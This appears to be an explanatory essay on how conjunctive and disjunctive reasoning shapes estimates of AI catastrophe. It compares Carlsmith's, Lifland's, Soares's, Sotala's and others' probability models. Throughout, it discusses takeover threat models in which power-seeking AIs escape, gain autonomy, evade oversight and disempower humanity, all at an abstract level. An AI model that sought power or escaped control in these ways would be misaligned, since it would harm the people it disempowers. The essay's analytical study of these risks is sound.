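A person can also make an event look likely by listing many ways it might happen and giving each a little too much probability. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each 10%, because anything lower sounds too sure. The chance that at least one occurs is then 65%. If each route deserved only 2%, the chance would be 18%. Few people publish such a calculation, and they are more likely to say that the case for disaster is disjunctive and let the audience imagine a large total, which is harder to check than a bad multiplication.

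Still, listing the routes to an outcome can correct a bias. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge by scenarios favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. People may therefore overrate both a vivid story about how an AI takes over and a careful plan for preventing it.

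Treating failures as separate ways to reach disaster, rather than as steps that must all happen, can change the estimate far more than adjusting their probabilities. Suppose three independent failures each have a 50% chance of happening: developers may fail to give a powerful AI the goals they intended, monitoring may fail to catch its misbehaviour, and people may fail to shut it down.

If three things each have an independent 50% chance of going wrong, and catastrophe requires all three to go wrong, its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. But if any one failure is enough to cause catastrophe, the chance of survival is 12.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 87.5%.

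Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the world. There are eight equally likely combinations of success and failure. Everyone agrees that catastrophe is avoided if every safeguard works and happens if every safeguard fails. The other six combinations are mixed, and they account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points. The probability of catastrophe is 12.5% if one working safeguard is enough to prevent it, 87.5% if one failure is enough to cause it, and 50% if it takes two failures.

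So the dispute is over which steps are required. The three failures in this example look like failures of separate safeguards around one AI, which favours the lower figure if each safeguard could stop a disaster alone. But there may be many AIs. If three developers each build one, and each AI has an independent 12.5% chance of getting past all its safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 33%. A realistic estimate will often have this form, with several routes to disaster and several steps along each.

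Positive correlation between the safeguards' failures raises the chance that all of them fail and lowers the chance that at least one does. If the three safeguards always succeed or fail together, both chances are 50%. So anyone who raises a conjunctive estimate because of hidden correlations should expect the same correlations to lower a disjunctive one.

### Turning the charge on Yudkowsky's pessimism

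A dialogue on Less Wrong applies Yudkowsky's own criticism to the kind of pessimism he defends. One character, Doomimir, argues that AIs which seem safe while weaker than humans will turn deadly once they are stronger and nobody can correct them. He supposes that two dozen things change between those two periods. Even if developers foresee most of the changes, he says, some of their solutions will fail on the first critical try, and they will face problems they never foresaw.

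The other character, Simplicia, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Doomimir has made *survival* the conjunction. If developers have a 95% chance of handling each of 24 changes, and the changes are independent, their chance of handling them all is only 29%. But if the correct overall chance is 90%, an independent estimate for each change would have to be about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. Simplicia takes this as a sign that the 24 problems are not really independent and that dividing the question this way was a poor choice.

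She uses programs that generate pictures as a comparison. A sceptic could once have listed everything such a program would have to get right, including hands, birds and pleasing colour combinations, and concluded that the task was hopeless. The programs exist anyway, because learning to do one of these things well goes along with learning to do the others. Doomimir dismisses her question as stupid and does not answer it.

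A commenter partly answered this by pointing out that early image generators were bad, but their developers could improve them over many attempts because a bad picture does little harm. In Doomimir's argument, the first serious failure is fatal, so the developers would not get those attempts. This difference is real, but it does not justify the multiplication. Even on a first try, one good method might solve most of the 24 problems together, and one mistaken assumption might spoil most of the solutions.

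Another commenter suggested looking at how developers have dealt with less serious problems. If a team keeps noticing and fixing problems only after they occur, that is evidence that it will not prevent the next one in time. A team that has repeatedly prevented problems gives somewhat more reason for hope.

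## Do later estimates treat AI catastrophe as conjunctive or disjunctive?

Much of the later argument concerns an estimate Joe Carlsmith made while at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The premises concern what he called APS systems, which are AIs that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, gave his own probabilities for the same premises.

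| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
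| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **30%** |

The last premise is separate because Carlsmith defined an existential catastrophe by how much of the future's value it destroys, and someone might expect AIs to run the world well. He called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable". Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the individual premises.

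He knew about the multiple-stage facacy and tried to guard against it. As a check, he cut the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. But he doubted that this removed much bias, since he was used to thinking in six steps. He added that the number of premises can make a conclusion seem to depend on fewer or more conditions than it does. He also treated the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. For example, somebody might accidentally release a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy. He thought such cases would add only a percentage point or two.

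### Where Carlsmith and Soares disagree

Nate Soares of MIRI used the three-premise version. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave these figures:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
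| The dangerous ones disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| **All three** | **5%** | **77%** |

Carlsmith and Soares each multiplied three conditional probabilities, and their answers differ by a factor of about 17. Their estimates differ by a factor of only 1.3 (65% against 85%) on the chance that APS systems will become possible by 2070, but by 2.7 on the difficulty of building safe systems and by 4.75 on the chance that dangerous ones would take over. If APS systems do become possible by 2070, the chance of catastrophe is 7% on Carlsmith's figures and 90% on Soares's.

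Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because he suspected himself of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could come by routes outside the three premises. But the fallacy cannot explain much of the gap between him and Carlsmith, because both used the same three premises. They disagreed about what a powerful AI could do. Soares expected ability to arrive in jumps. He argued that an AI 90% of the way through designing a deadly nanomachine does not have one that is 90% as deadly, so the world might see little damage before an AI could kill everyone. Carlsmith, in his replies, was unsure. He thought dangerous technologies might improve steadily, as aeroplanes did after the first ones could barely fly. His report gives weight to "warning shots", smaller disasters that would push people to act before the worst happened.

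Lifland objected to how Carlsmith had divided up the problem. He compared the problem to a board game, where good players try to reach a position from which they will probably win. For AI, that would be a world where nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity and this is likely to last. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to ask whether some particular AI will take over. Lifland thought this biased readers towards low estimates, because they would forget how many developers there might be and would hesitate to give any premise as high a probability as it deserved.

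He has a point about the fourth premise in particular, which is disjunctive because it is true if any deployed systems, from any developers, do enough damage. Carlsmith agreed that the report could have stressed the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland's own estimate of 30% also shows that the six premises don't have to lead to a low probability.

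### Survival as the conjunction

EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a wiki entry, classes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive and contrasts it with a post that Soares published in July 2022. There Soares put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He argued that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival is the narrow target. Three broad conditions have to hold:

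- **The world has to allow a good outcome.** There must be some way of using an early AGI to stop anyone else from destroying the world. A leading organisation must know of it, accept it, and have the time to build an AGI safely, and governments must not get in the way.
- **Researchers have to solve the technical problem.** They must notice every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
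- **The organisation has to behave well.** Its staff must care about safety in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, notice warning signs, and keep the technology from leaking.

Soares saw that readers might accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He accepted that the conditions are correlated and that some trade off, since a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. But he answered that the correlation comes mainly from humanity's general competence, which he thought was poor. He cited the American government's response to COVID-19, including its ban on private testing.

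Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and meets each of the three conditions with probability 0.9, and a 90% chance that it is not and meets each with probability 0.2. Someone who ignored the correlation would give each condition its average probability of 0.27 and put survival at 2%. The correct answer is 8%, four times as high, which still leaves a 92% chance of ruin. Over nine-tenths of that 8% comes from the case in which humanity is competent. Soares can therefore admit the correlation and keep his conclusion, but that conclusion then rests almost entirely on one judgement about humanity's competence, and a longer list of conditions adds little support.

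Critics thought Soares had not done enough to support that judgement. One commenter found many statements of his beliefs in the post but few mechanisms or counterarguments, so readers could judge each requirement only by whether it sounded plausible. The same commenter expected the US Department of Defense to handle a threat from AGI, and thought it much more competent than the agencies that dealt with COVID-19. Another pointed out that the post never states one of its main assumptions, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. A defender replied that evolution never selected human brains for science, so a machine deliberately built for it should be far better. This is an argument for the unstated assumption, but it does not show that scientific ability would be enough to win.

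### Many routes to each step

The researcher Kaj Sotala also calls AI risk disjunctive, but for a different reason. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), he objects that most discussion assumes a single story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The chapter he was summarising, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), considers alternatives at each point in that story. An AI might become dangerous because spare hardware lets it run in many copies, because it thinks faster, or because it improves its own design. A group of AIs might also gain power together. The chapter also covers several ways an AI could gain autonomy and several points at which it might turn against people.

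Sotala also weakened the scenario's final requirement. Earlier writers usually asked whether an AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world completely. He thought it sufficient to ask whether an AI could gain a "major" one, enough to threaten a catastrophe for human society. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would meet this standard without dominating the world. Muehlhauser had already weakened the requirement in SI's argument in the same way.

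An AI in these scenarios still has to become capable, gain the freedom to act, and act against humanity, but each step can happen in several ways. If each step had only one route, with a probability of 30%, the probability of all three steps happening would be 2.7%. With three independent 30% routes to each step, every step would have a probability of about 66%, and the probability of all three would be about 28%.

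That tenfold increase depends on the routes being independent, and some of Sotala's probably are not. Spare hardware would help an AI both think faster and copy itself. The routes' probabilities also can't simply be added together. His earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and notes that several could happen together. For example, people might gradually hand much of the economy to an AI that then finds a way to make itself far more powerful. Sotala gives a good reason not to dismiss the risk after finding a flaw in one scenario, but he does not say how much the other scenarios should add to the risk.

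### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from four ways humanity might avoid destruction. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AIs do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The paper compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the paper calculates the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

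This is the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's. If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It is 66% for a pessimist who gives each safeguard a 10% chance, and 0.01% for an optimist who gives each 90%. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give this as the ratio between their chances of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and differ by a factor of about three.

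The paper's main advance is to make sceptics defend a particular way of surviving instead of just calling the disaster speculative. Cappelen and colleagues argue that this leaves optimists in a difficult position. Someone who gives an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful must be more than 75% sure of good goals or successful oversight to keep the risk below 5%. But 75% is less demanding than it sounds, because giving each of those two safeguards an even chance is enough to reach it.

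Their better argument is that oversight would have to keep working for thousands of years, because they ask whether humanity will survive that long. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance that it lasted 1,000 years would be only 37%. What looks like a single layer of protection may therefore be a long conjunction. This horizon also makes their results hard to compare with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070. Their definition of destruction also includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, but not AIs merely holding political control.

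### From five ways out to 2.6%

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is its thesis. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6%. He listed five ways in which humanity might escape, and Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, checked their meaning with him before writing a reply:

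1. People never build AIs that could seize power (10%).
2. Ordinary training with human feedback is enough to make nearly all of them safe (70%).
3. If it isn't, researchers invent other methods that work (70%).
4. If those fail too, people catch AIs doing something frightening, shut them down and ban them until the problem is solved (60%).
5. If all of that fails, advanced AIs turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

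The chance that none of these happens is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The blogger knew of the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because he said he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He contrasted his case with Silver's forecast, in which Trump would very likely pass the remaining stages if he passed the first three. The blogger saw no such near-certainty about AI, and thought people might still survive even if they built misaligned AIs and no warning came.

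Harms replied that stating a condition does not mean one has imagined it properly. The blogger had also defended his figures by taking "the outside view on each step", meaning that he kept his confidence moderate because each step is controversial. Harms objected that the outside view makes little sense deep inside a chain of imagined worlds. If somebody guesses that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for any one year, the guesses imply a 63% chance of extinction over the century. In this example the careless method makes disaster look likely, so the objection applies to pessimists too.

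Small changes to the blogger's inputs move his answer a long way:

| Change to the inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| People are certain to build such AIs | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training has a 50% chance of being enough | 4.3% |
| Ordinary training has a 90% chance of being enough | 0.9% |
| Ordinary training and the other methods each have a 50% chance | 7.2% |
| The same, and a shutdown has a 30% chance | 12.6% |

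The two 70% figures deserve the most scrutiny. Together they imply a 91% chance that somebody makes these AIs safe in one way or another, which is a much more confident claim than either figure alone. If ordinary training had failed, that would be evidence that the problem is hard. The blogger may have allowed for this, but a reader cannot tell from the number. His first stage hardly affects the result, and it does not bear on the book's thesis, which is about what happens *if* somebody builds the AI.

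Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI to do something terrible. One rogue AI might hold humanity hostage with a weapon, even if nearly all other AIs were safe. Humans might gradually lose power as AIs outcompeted them or as people gave up more and more to keep pace. There may also be dangers nobody has thought of.

The first of these does not count against the 2.6%, which is explicitly about misaligned AI. The blogger put the risk of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so his total is nearer 10%. Leaving out the single rogue AI is more serious, because the second stage covers only whether nearly all AIs are safe. Gradual loss of power is also hard to fit into the fourth stage, since there might never be a frightening moment when people decided to shut everything down. Still, the two men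 are close on what to do. The blogger called even a 2.6% risk insane and wanted the world to do far more about it.

### What if a premise comes true?

Yudkowsky returned to Carlsmith's estimate in the comments on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a Less Wrong post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris had argued that people who seek modest changes at AI companies are under more pressure to reason carefully than people who campaign for radical ones, and Yudkowsky offered Carlsmith's report as a counterexample. He described its 5% estimate as a multiple-stage fallacy that "involved only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI", and thought moderates had believed such things because they sounded reasonable.

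A commenter answered that this was false as stated. The 80% was for *strong incentives* to build *APS systems*, a much narrower claim than that anyone would try to build an agent. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter still agreed with him that the report commits the fallacy, because AIs could easily take over even if there were no strong incentives to build that exact kind of system.

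The commenter put the premise at 90%. Somebody else offered to bet against such a low number. He suggested that spending more than $1 billion a year on building such systems should count as a strong incentive, and thought the premise was already true on that definition. The commenter had a much larger sum in mind, and was asking what people would want to build once APS systems became feasible, when some other kind of AI might be more useful. He later moved to about 95%. As Carlsmith explains the term, there is an incentive to make flammable tables if people want tables and nobody can make any other kind. But he does not say how large an incentive has to be to count as strong, so two people can look at the same spending and disagree about whether his premise has come true.

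If it has, the 80% becomes 100%, and Carlsmith's product rises from 5.1% to 6.4%. If it also becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, the product rises to 9.9%. That is still just below the "more than 10%" he reached in 2022, so by then he must also have raised his estimate for the later premises or for routes outside them.

Carlsmith estimated the other four probabilities on the assumption that the first two premises were true, so they should not rise merely because those premises have come true. The outcome is also only weak evidence against his forecasting, since events to which a good forecaster gives 80% should happen four times in five. If one forecaster had said 80% and another 99%, and they had seemed equally trustworthy beforehand, the outcome would raise the probability that the second was the better guide only from 50% to 55%. Another commenter said that people should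 give credit for predictions made in advance and ignore later claims that the answer had been obvious.

How a premise comes true can be much more informative than the fact that it does. Carlsmith would have reason to raise his 65% for serious damage after deployment if companies rushed to sell agents they knew were unreliable, and to lower it if they held back profitable systems until they had fixed them. In both cases the incentives would be strong, so the second premise would be true.
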